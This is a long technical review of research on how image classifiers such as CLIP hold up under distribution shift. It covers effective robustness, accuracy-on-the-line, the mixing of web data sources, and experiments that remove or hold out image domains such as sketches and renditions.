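Models' accuracy on unshifted data closely predicted their accuracy on shifted data. A line fitted to the standard models explained nearly all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main ones above the line had been trained on extra data, but their gains on ImageNetV2 were small.

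| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet pictures from 11,000 classes | +2.1 points |
| ResNeXt (several versions) | 1 billion Instagram pictures | +1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million pictures from JFT-300M, a private Google collection | +1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million pictures | −0.23 points |

More training data did not always bring larger gains. The full ImageNet collection has only about 14 million pictures, yet the network trained on part of it gained the most. The last two networks used the same pictures but had different results. They differ in design and in training method, since EfficientNet-L2 was trained partly on labels assigned by an earlier network. EfficientNet-L2's accuracy still dropped by 7.5 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 points predicted by the line.

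On ImageNet-R, extra data produced much larger gains, up to 29.1 points, though again not for every model. The best augmentation, DeepAugment combined with AugMix, gained 11.2 points. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection process, so other kinds of pictures may help little on it, whereas web collections contain many of the drawings and paintings that ImageNet-R tests, which is the contamination problem again. Taori and colleagues concluded that broader training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts. Adversarial training also helped on some of them, but it usually lowered accuracy.

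Taori and colleagues attribute the robustness benefit to diversity in their introduction and to size in their conclusion, but they did not measure diversity. One of their experiments is evidence against size alone as the explanation. They trained networks on a half, a quarter and so on down to a thirty-second of the ImageNet training set, and others on 500, 250 and 125 of its classes. The networks with more data were more accurate, but their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Because the training sets were random subsets of a single collection, this result doesn't rule out a benefit from pictures of a different kind, or one that appears only in training sets larger than ImageNet. Taori and colleagues mention both possibilities.

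The survey also found that, among the non-standard models, robustness to altered pictures barely predicted robustness on new photographs. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to distortions, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Neither figure indicates a trade-off, which would produce a clearly negative correlation. Some distortions, such as changed brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than others did. But networks trained on those two distortions were not much more robust on the new photographs, so the link is probably not causal.

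### CLIP's zero-shot classifier

Nearly every model in that survey had trained on ImageNet, if only in a last round of fine-tuning. CLIP made it possible to test a network that had not. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which uses only the names of the classes, with ImageNet models on seven natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and two sets of video frames. A ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes on those shifts as on ImageNet. The best zero-shot CLIP model has about the same accuracy as ResNet-101 on ImageNet but does far better on the shifted sets. The zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. *Interpreting CLIP* also places OpenAI's zero-shot models well above the ImageNet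 line on the average of five natural shifts.

Many readers took this as proof that training on broad data improves robustness. The earlier survey had found gains of one or two points on ImageNetV2 from extra data, whereas a network trained on 400 million varied web pictures had removed most of the gap. The comparison held ImageNet accuracy constant, so the network's general quality couldn't explain the result. The mechanism was also plausible, since a model that has never trained on ImageNet cannot have learned the spurious correlations peculiar to it.

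Radford and colleagues noted that the variety of CLIP's data, its use of captions or the absence of ImageNet training could be responsible for its robustness, and they tested the last of these. They kept the CLIP network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its features with ImageNet's labelled pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy over the seven shifts fell slightly. It rose on ImageNetV2 but fell on ImageNet-A (by 1.9 points), ImageNet-Sketch (by 2.8), ObjectNet (by 3.8) and ImageNet-R (by 4.7). Almost all of the effective robustness disappeared, mainly because the accuracy expected under shift is much higher for a model at 85.4% on ImageNet than for one at 76%. The original classifier and the new one both used features learned from the same 400 million pictures, so broad pre-training data is not sufficient for high effective robustness.

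The advantage also did not extend to synthetic shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models beat comparable ImageNet models on natural shifts but generally not on the other kinds of shift it tested. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) reports that a large CLIP model kept 94% of its ImageNet accuracy on natural shifts but only 68% on synthetic ones. EfficientNet-L2, which was trained without captions, kept 81% and 82%, respectively.

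### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness assumes that models without special robustness fall on a line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to test how far this holds. For each pair of distributions, they trained many models on the first, measured accuracy on both, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on the probit scale. Many of the models were trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes.

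| Training data | Shifted test data | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of its collection process | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with fog added | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | New cameras, networks pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
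| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with Gaussian noise added | 0.44 |

Where the linear fit is close, it holds for old methods such as nearest neighbours as well as for deep networks. A network stays on the line throughout training. Networks trained on 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 also lie on the line, which agrees with the ImageNet subsampling result that more data of the same kind moves a model up the line but not off it.

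Miller and colleagues offer a small model of why this happens. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is a list of d numbers with mean μy and independent normal noise of variance σ². A linear rule with weights θ, scaled to length 1, is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ). The shift multiplies the mean by α and the noise by γ, and pushes the mean a distance β in a random direction Δ. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

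Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. The term θ·Δ is therefore close to zero, and all linear rules lie near one line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a rule with 90% accuracy before the shift has about 81.5% after it, and one with 99% falls to about 94.8%.

The argument holds only if the rule was chosen without any information about Δ. Pre-training data can provide such information, in which case θ·Δ need not be small and the model can rise above the line. On this account, extra data helps if it contains information about the direction of the shift, regardless of how much data there is.

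In all three tasks that Miller and colleagues plotted, networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned did better on both the ordinary and the shifted data than networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, the pre-trained networks fell on the same line relating performance on the two kinds of data as the networks trained from scratch, so their effective robustness was zero. On the wildlife cameras they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that pre-training on ImageNet makes a network better at handling varied camera angles, which helps with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are always taken from straight above.

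Gaussian noise breaks the pattern for a reason the model predicts. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together, but ordinary Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, so it alters the correlations between pixels as well as the amount of variation. When Miller and colleagues added noise whose pixels varied together in the same way as those in CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

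### Cases where the two accuracies move in opposite directions

The worst exception is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides used to test whether a model can find tumours in images from a hospital that was not in its training data. Networks with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one, so accuracy on the training hospitals cannot be used to choose between them.

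Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals can be less accurate on a new one. They took ten networks, each trained on slides from several hospitals from a different random starting point, and froze all but the last layer. They then retrained that layer from ten random starts per network, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all ten networks, longer retraining raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The differences were small, so they trained a second batch with a penalty that pushed the classifiers to rely on different features, and the accuracies of this batch varied much more widely. For several networks, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the familiar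 ones, then fell as accuracy on the familiar ones kept rising.

The mechanism is the same as in the sea turtle and tortoise example, where a model that relies on the background gains accuracy on ordinary pictures and loses it on shifted ones. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data and nuisance features, which carry no real information about the label, can together also be enough to reverse the slope. They prove a lower bound on the shifted error of linear classifiers under these conditions.

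Teney and colleagues also explain why earlier surveys missed these cases. When they kept only the classifiers trained for the full ten passes and plotted all ten groups together, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Surveys of published models are selective in much the same way. Developers normally publish the version with the best ordinary accuracy, so the surveys omit versions with lower ordinary accuracy but better accuracy on shifted data.

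Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets. In one, a small language model sorts the abstracts of scientific papers by subject, and the test abstracts come from a different period, so inverse patterns can occur in unaltered data. Another, Waterbirds, is weaker evidence because its makers deliberately reversed the link between bird and background in the test set. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common the problem is. The close fits on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2 remain valid, but they come from mild shifts and do not show that severe shifts will behave the same way. More data from the same source would not help much, since a larger sample has the same biases.

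### Models that differ in several ways at once

Even where the line is reliable, a model may sit above it for reasons other than its training data. Feuer and colleagues compared more than 200 models and counted a model as robust if it reached at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of its accuracy under shift. Only three models qualified on natural shifts: CLIP and two later systems of the same type, ALIGN and BASIC. All three learned from captions, used at least 400 million noisily labelled examples, had a large network and trained for a long time. Because they share all four properties, the comparison cannot establish which properties matter, or whether all of them do.

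Some of their other figures separate the causes a little.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Share kept on natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large vision transformer | 400 million captioned pictures | 75.5% | 93.8% |
| CLIP, smaller vision transformer | The same | 63.3% | 76.7% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | The same | 59.8% | 70.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | About 12 million captioned pictures | 36.0% | 71.5% |
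| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million pictures without captions, and ImageNet | 88.3% | 80.7% |

The three CLIP networks trained on the same pictures, but the share of their accuracy that they kept under shift ranges from 71% to 94%, so network design and size must account for part of CLIP's advantage by this measure. The two ResNet-50 networks kept almost the same share although one had over thirty times as much data. This is some evidence that the kind of data matters more than the quantity, but the ratio favours models with low accuracy. Multiplying the two percentages gives a rough shifted accuracy of 42% for the first ResNet-50 and 26% for the second. The same calculation gives about 71% for both the large CLIP model and EfficientNet-L2, so someone who needed labels for shifted pictures would have had little reason to prefer the CLIP model, although it is the only one of the two that is robust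 by Feuer and colleagues' definition.

Surveys may also give CLIP an advantage over ImageNet models. CLIP can build a new classifier for each test set from that set's own class names, whereas an ImageNet model's 1,000 fixed classes have to be mapped to those of the test set. Radford and colleagues found that using each set's own names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly because of gains on a few sets whose classes match ImageNet's poorly. The phrases containing the class names can help further by describing the shift, a hint that an ordinary classifier doesn't get. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses a phrase that describes the picture as a sketch for ImageNet-Sketch and as an artistic rendering for ImageNet-R.

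### Two baselines instead of one

Another problem is that the ImageNet line favours networks trained on other data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, by Shi, Carlini and colleagues, shows this by changing the reference distribution. Networks trained on YFCC-15M look more robust on ImageNetV2 than networks trained on ImageNet when ImageNet accuracy is on the horizontal axis, but less robust when accuracy on a YFCC test set is used instead. In each case, the networks not trained on the reference distribution do worse on it, so the line predicts lower accuracy under shift for them.

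Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary accuracies at once:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

Here x is accuracy on ImageNet, y is accuracy on a test set from the other training collection, and effective robustness is again the actual score minus the prediction β. They applied this measure to networks trained on YFCC-15M and to networks trained on 15 million captioned pictures from LAION, a larger web collection. Averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero for the LAION networks and from 2.59 to 0.77 for the YFCC networks.

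The group averages are near zero partly because Shi and colleagues fitted the formula's three adjustable numbers to the same networks they were judging. The quality of the fit is better evidence. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation among the ImageNet, LAION and mixed networks, and the two accuracies together explained 98%. Shi and colleagues also tried the formula on networks that had not been used in the fit, which were LAION-trained networks from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. These networks' apparent gain fell from 39.8 points to 7.5 on ImageNet-R and from 38.9 to −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch.

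The web data did have an effect, since the LAION networks label more of ImageNet-R's pictures correctly than ImageNet networks with the same ImageNet accuracy. A value of zero means that a network does as well on the shifted pictures as its results on the two training distributions suggest. If LAION contains many drawings, a network that has learned to recognise drawings will score well on LAION's own test set, so the formula will predict good performance on ImageNet-R. A value of zero therefore fits the idea that broad data helps by including the test domain or something close to it, and counts against the idea that such data gives a network a general ability to handle unfamiliar pictures.

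The method requires a test set from every training distribution, which rules out models trained on private data, including OpenAI's original CLIP. It also assumes that the training collections resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted test sets. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it is no longer clear whether sets such as ImageNet-R are out-of-distribution for networks trained on large web collections.

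### Recent vision models

Ordinary ImageNet accuracy now hardly separates the leading image networks. *MoE-ViE* (2026) trains a simple classifier on the fixed features of several of them. SigLIP2, InternViT-6B, PE-Core and the paper's own network score between 88.3% and 88.9%. With 50,000 test photographs, each score has a margin of error of about 0.3 points.

Models trained on captioned images still perform best on the shifted test sets. *IronViT* (2026) tested several networks zero-shot on ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A under one procedure. PE-Core and SigLIP2, both trained directly on images paired with text, had the highest averages. These averages do not show which of the five sets still separate the best models, and ObjectNet was not tested.

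In the earlier surveys, scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch changed most with the training data. The OpenCLIP networks trained on LAION appeared to gain nearly 40 points over a single baseline on these two sets, compared with 6.9 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNetV2. Both sets consist of drawings and other renditions, where a high score is most likely to reflect similar pictures in the training data. That explanation is less likely for ObjectNet's household photographs.

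ImageNet-A is a special case because its images were chosen from those that one network, ResNet-50, misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet went with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. They compare it with Swag, a language test filtered in a similar way, on which the best model scored 59% at publication and BERT scored 86% two months later. A large improvement on a filtered test may therefore mean only that newer models no longer share the old model's weaknesses.

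## Experiments that control which kinds of images are in the training set

The surveys could not show why CLIP is robust, because published models differ in their images, captions, size and training method at the same time. Several research groups have since trained networks that differ in only one of these. Training is expensive, so these networks are mostly smaller than OpenAI's best and much less accurate, and the differences between their scores matter more than the scores themselves.

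### Captions, prompts and training method

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the prompts and the contrastive loss. The prompts are the phrases that stand for the classes at test time. The contrastive loss is CLIP's training objective, which matches each picture with its own caption and not with others.

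To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues built a dataset of pictures with both captions and class labels. Many of ImageNet's photographs come from Flickr, and they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one ResNet-50 on the pictures and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with ImageNet's class labels. The caption network reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label network 48.7%. But on most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of network fell on roughly the same line relating ordinary to shifted accuracy, so captions did not noticeably change effective robustness when the pictures were the same. Neither kind came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models.

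OpenAI's text network had learned from 400 million captions, so it might have contributed something that half a million captions could not. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with OpenAI's text network instead of a new one. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

They also tried the reverse, keeping a web collection's pictures and discarding nearly all of its text. They started with a vision transformer trained on the YFCC-15M pictures, without captions, to match two altered versions of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, while a CLIP network trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, although the first had no language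 model.

Prompts did not matter either. In more than a hundred trials with different wordings, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses also makes it look more robust while lowering its accuracy, because a random guess among 1,000 classes is right about 0.1% of the time on any test set, shifted or not. Contrastive training was also insufficient, since three kinds of network pre-trained contrastively on ImageNet's pictures showed little or no effective robustness.

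For the effect of the number of images, Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier finding that networks trained on random subsets of a training set fall on the same line, rather than running a new experiment. That finding came from collections hundreds of times smaller than CLIP's. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) later ran a closer test in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, training CLIP networks on 10, 50 and 100 million pictures from LAION. The lines for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch hardly moved.

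Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes from a "more diverse" training distribution, but they compared data sources without varying diversity itself. Their experiments are good evidence that the source of the images affects robustness, but much weaker evidence about which property of the source is responsible. YFCC's advantage is also small on the two-baseline measure of Shi and colleagues.

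### Mixing web sources

If the source of the training images determines robustness, mixing several sources might combine their strengths. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested this with six sources: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (also from web pages), RedCaps (from the discussion site Reddit), Shutterstock (a seller of stock images) and Wikipedia. They trained CLIP networks on 5 to 15 million captioned pictures from each source.

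No data source was the most robust on every test set. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch and RedCaps on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were all well ahead of the rest on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2, models trained on all six sources followed the same line. RedCaps comes from forums chosen because they post mostly photographs, and ObjectNet consists of household photographs, so RedCaps's lead there suggests that training on a source helps most with test images similar to those in the source.

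Nguyen and colleagues then trained networks on 7.5 million pictures from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. These networks were more robust than those trained on 15 million YFCC pictures but less robust than those trained on 15 million LAION pictures. As the proportion of LAION pictures increased, the line moved smoothly from YFCC's to LAION's. Training on all 30 million pictures from both sources gave nearly the same line as the even mixture of 15 million, so the mixture's lower robustness compared with LAION alone did not come from having fewer LAION pictures. Mixtures of more sources showed the same pattern, as did ordinary classifiers trained on a mixture of two collections of tiny images.

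Nguyen and colleagues call this dilution, because adding a second source weakens the robustness that the better one provides. They also found that averaging the outputs of two networks, one trained on YFCC and one on LAION, gave results on the same line as a single network trained on the mixture. The mixed networks behaved more like the compromise in the earlier example with two noisy cues than like the rule that switches weights. A developer can estimate how robust a mixture will be by averaging the outputs of existing networks, without training a new one.

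Adding a source can dilute a network's effective robustness without reducing the number of shifted pictures it labels correctly, because more data can also move the network further up its line. Dilution still counts against the idea that more sources make a network more robust to everything. For sketches, the best single source gave more effective robustness than a mixture that included it.

### Removing the images most like the test set

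The differences between sources could arise because some contain more pictures resembling the test set. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by deleting such pictures from LAION. They measured the similarity of two pictures by comparing the lists of numbers that an existing CLIP network produces for them. A similarity near 1 means the pictures are almost the same in content and style.

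LAION contains parts of the test sets. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch have a near-duplicate in LAION, while 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set. A LAION-trained CLIP network was also more accurate on test sketches that were more similar to its training pictures. It correctly labelled 35% of the sketches whose closest training picture had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training data.

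Mayilvahanan and colleagues then retrained CLIP on reduced versions of LAION, starting from the 199 million pictures left after removing duplicates. Deleting the pictures closest to the test set lowered accuracy much faster than deleting pictures at random. Deleting the most distant pictures did little harm until half were gone, and even raised accuracy slightly. A network trained on 100 million pictures, chosen for closeness to six ImageNet-style test sets, performed about as well as one trained on all 199 million. The discarded half was presumably very varied, but that variety did not help on these tests. It might help on others, since the selection was based on these test sets.

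In their main experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed pictures from LAION so that it was no closer to a test set than ImageNet is. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that one. This removed far more than near-duplicates. Accuracy on the corresponding test sets fell only slightly, although they had expected a large drop. They concluded that close matches could not explain most of CLIP's performance and that some other property of LAION must be responsible.

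This result is weaker evidence than it seemed at the time that broad data gives a network a general ability to handle unfamiliar pictures. The procedure compares individual pictures, so it can leave a whole style in the training set. If a test set contains a sketch of a violin, the procedure deletes LAION's sketches of violins but keeps a sketch of a windmill if no test picture is close to it. A network can still learn from millions of such sketches how line drawings relate to real objects.

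### Training on photographs alone

Most of the same researchers later set out to remove all renditions from a web-scale training set. To do this, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted about 200 million images automatically in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*.

They first labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand, along with 1,000 from each of twelve test sets, as photographs, renditions or ambiguous. They decided most cases by texture. A picture that preserved fine surface detail counted as a photograph, even with a watermark or a fake background, and one with flat or simplified texture counted as a rendition. A tattoo on a clearly visible arm was ambiguous. Two more people relabelled 3,000 of the pictures, and the majority vote matched the original label 93% of the time.

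Two classifiers were trained on 13,000 of the labelled LAION pictures, one to find photographs and the other to find renditions. Each used a confidence threshold at which 98% of the validation pictures it accepted were correct. This kept the two groups clean, but the photograph classifier found only 41% of the validation photographs and the rendition classifier only 35% of the renditions. The resulting datasets were LAION-Natural, with about 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions. Nearly two thirds of the collection went into neither.

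With less strict classifier settings, renditions made up an estimated 13.9% of LAION (about 28 million images) and 1.2% of ImageNet's training set (about 15,000). Classifier results also showed that the reduced collection from the 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues still contained at least 6.4% renditions (about 12 million), compared with at least 16 million before the deletions. About three quarters of the clearest renditions therefore remained, which may be why accuracy had barely fallen.

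The test sets needed cleaning as well. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R pictures labelled by hand, only 859 were clearly renditions. Applying the strict classifiers reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 pictures to 15,847.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP networks from scratch on four sets of about 57 million pictures. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests. The photograph average covers ImageNet's own test set, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and the photographs in DomainNet, a collection with 345 classes and six domains. The rendition average covers ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's other five domains (paintings, clipart, infographics, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles).

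| Training set | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random pictures from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP's success on renditions might come from a general ability to cope with new styles, learned from varied pictures, or from having trained on renditions. Both explanations predict that a network trained on all of LAION will do well on renditions, but they make different predictions for a network trained on varied photographs and no renditions. A network trained on 57 million such photographs from all over the web, over forty times as many pictures as ImageNet provides, labelled fewer than half as many renditions correctly as the networks that had trained on some. So for renditions, most of the apparent benefit of broad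 data came from having renditions in the training set.

Adding more photographs does not seem to close the gap. At every training set size from 4 million to 57 million pictures, networks trained on photographs were about as accurate as LAION-trained networks on photographs, but had about 40% of their accuracy on most rendition sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this to hold for larger collections, which is plausible but untested.

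Networks still learn something about drawings from photographs, since the average accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, which is 0.5% or less on each of these sets. When the researchers added renditions to photograph sets of different sizes, networks with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The researchers also did not match the objects shown in the photographs and the renditions, so some of the gain could come from learning about objects that are rare in the photographs. In that case, however, one would expect accuracy on photographs to rise as well, and it fell slightly.

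The experiment also leaves part of CLIP's robustness unexplained. On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, the networks trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as networks trained on all of LAION, so renditions in the training data cannot account for this robustness. LAION may contain more photographs of objects in odd positions or cluttered rooms than ImageNet does, which would be another kind of contamination, or varied photographs may help more generally. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it only sorted images into photographs and renditions.

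Replacing 16 million photographs, more than a quarter of the training set, with renditions lowered accuracy on photographs by 1.1 points and raised it on renditions by 24.3. Mixing domains can dilute effective robustness, as it did in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, but the resulting network can still be nearly as accurate on one domain as a network trained only on that domain, and far more accurate on the other.

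The best ratio of renditions to photographs is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The text puts it between 1:3 and 1:1, but the caption of the corresponding figure puts it between 1:1 and 3:1. Only an even split falls in both ranges. The accuracies in the table don't resolve the contradiction. The two mixtures there have ratios of about 1:3.4 and 1:2.6, and the one with more renditions has the better average, which is consistent with either range. "Best" here also assumes that photographs and renditions matter equally.

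### Holding out one domain at a time

LAION-Natural removes every kind of rendition at once, so it doesn't test whether training on paintings and clipart makes a network better on sketches, which is closer to what people usually mean by training on more kinds of data. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this on a smaller scale in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They started with DomainNet's photographs and the captioned ImageNet photographs that Fang and colleagues had assembled, then added DomainNet's other domains in various combinations.

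They set aside 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes, including banana, lion and saxophone, for testing. When sketches were the test domain, every network labeled sketches of those 15 classes, choosing among all 345 names. The training sets for each test domain were similar in size, so a network trained on more domains was trained on fewer pictures from each. The accuracies below are averages over three training runs.

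| Training pictures | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the four other domains | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Photographs and 330 classes of the test domain | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| Photographs, the four other domains and 330 classes of the test domain | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
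| Photographs and all classes of all five domains | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

Adding the four other domains raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, although the training set contained no sketches from DomainNet. Adding sketches of the test classes as well raised it to 44.3%, so the other domains alone produced about 43% of the total improvement. They produced 44% of it for clipart but only 8% for doodles, and they made no difference for paintings.

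The choice of added domains mattered more than the number. When Kempf and colleagues added domains to the training set one at a time, clipart and paintings raised accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and doodles made little difference or slightly lowered it. Sketches were the most useful addition for recognizing clipart. Other network architectures also did better on sketches when trained on more domains, but their gains were smaller.

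The benefit shrank when the starting collection was larger and already more varied. With Conceptual Captions 12M as the base, adding domains only raised accuracy on sketches from 48.3% to 51.2%. Kempf and colleagues point out that this collection already contains many sketches and clipart pictures, and DomainNet's pictures made up a smaller part of the total. With a 3-million-picture version of the collection, the extra domains helped on sketches but not on clipart.

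These results are compatible with those from LAION-Natural. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the test domain and everything similar to it, and accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. Kempf and colleagues removed only the test domain, and accuracy fell by much less where related domains remained. In both studies, a network trained only on photographs did badly on sketches. Wider training data seem to help with an unseen kind of picture when some of the training pictures resemble it. This agrees with the theoretical bound for several training domains, which depends on how far the test distribution is from the closest mixture of the training domains.

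Domain contamination is a matter of degree. Clipart and sketches, for example, both have strong outlines and little surface texture. If a network trained on clipart does well on sketches, someone who treats the two as separate domains will say that it generalised, while someone who treats both as "drawings" will say that it had trained on the test domain. The accuracy is the same either way, but the two descriptions lead to different expectations about how the network will do on a style that resembles nothing in the training set.

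Doodles are the closest thing to such a style in DomainNet, and the networks failed on them. Even a network that had trained on doodles of 330 other classes labelled only 1.7% of the test doodles correctly, although it reached 50.7% on doodles of classes it had trained on. Half of the captions named the picture's style, which might have led the network to treat doodles as a separate subject, but removing the style from the captions lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar classes to 0.7%. Kempf and colleagues then identified the neurons that mattered most for each class in each domain, and found that doodles shared fewer of them with other domains. The network may have learned a separate way of recognising doodles that could not use what it had learned about bananas and lions from other pictures. This evidence is correlational, so the separate processing could be either a cause or a result of the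 failure to generalise.

### Seeing only some classes of a domain

Surprisingly, for most domains, training on images of some classes helped little or not at all with the other classes in that domain. A network trained on sketches of 330 classes scored 28.1% on sketches of the remaining 15, slightly below the 30.1% scored by a network trained on no sketches.

Kempf and colleagues suspected a spurious correlation. Every training sketch belonged to one of the 330 classes, so the network could learn that sketches never show test classes such as bananas or lions. When it then had to classify test sketches among all 345 classes, it would tend to pick one it had seen in sketches. To check, they replaced the training sketches with sketches of objects outside the 345 classes. Accuracy on the test classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, well above the 30.1% of the network trained without sketches. Sketches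 of other objects help, provided that they don't teach the network to favour wrong answers that are possible in the test.

This offers another explanation for why CLIP did so well after Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted LAION's closest matches in 2023. The deletions removed many sketches of the tested objects but left sketches of other things, much as in the more successful version of this experiment. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the network combined what it had learned about sketches in general with what it had learned about the objects from photographs. They have not tested this on LAION, and they note that other factors could be involved.

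Kempf and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers trained with class labels also became more robust with more domains, but CLIP networks were consistently more robust than the classifiers. Citing other research, they suggest that richer captions could be the reason. Fang and colleagues, however, had found no benefit from captions on ImageNet's photographs. Captions may matter more when the images come from several domains, but neither experiment varied captions and domains together.

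### Quantity and variety in pre-training

All of these networks were tested without fine-tuning. Developers often fine-tune a pre-trained network for their own task, and variety in the pre-training data may matter less after fine-tuning. Ramanujan and colleagues studied this by changing one property of the pre-training data at a time and fine-tuning each network on the same 129,809 pictures from iWildCam, a wildlife-camera task. Miller and colleagues had found that networks were more robust on this task if they were pre-trained on ImageNet.

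| Property of the pre-training data | What they compared | Effect on robustness to new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pictures | 5,000 up to all of ImageNet | More pictures helped; 25,000 gave a clear benefit and 5,000 gave almost none |
| Detail of the labels | The same pictures sorted into 5 to 1,000 classes | Finer labels helped somewhat |
| Subject | Animals or inanimate objects, about 600,000 pictures each | About the same |
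| Number of classes | More classes, or more pictures in each | No difference at a fixed total |
| Variety within a class | 4, 8 or 12 subclasses in each class | No difference at a fixed total |
| Source | ImageNet, wildlife photographs, AI-generated pictures or fractals, 150,000 each | Fractals helped much less than the others |

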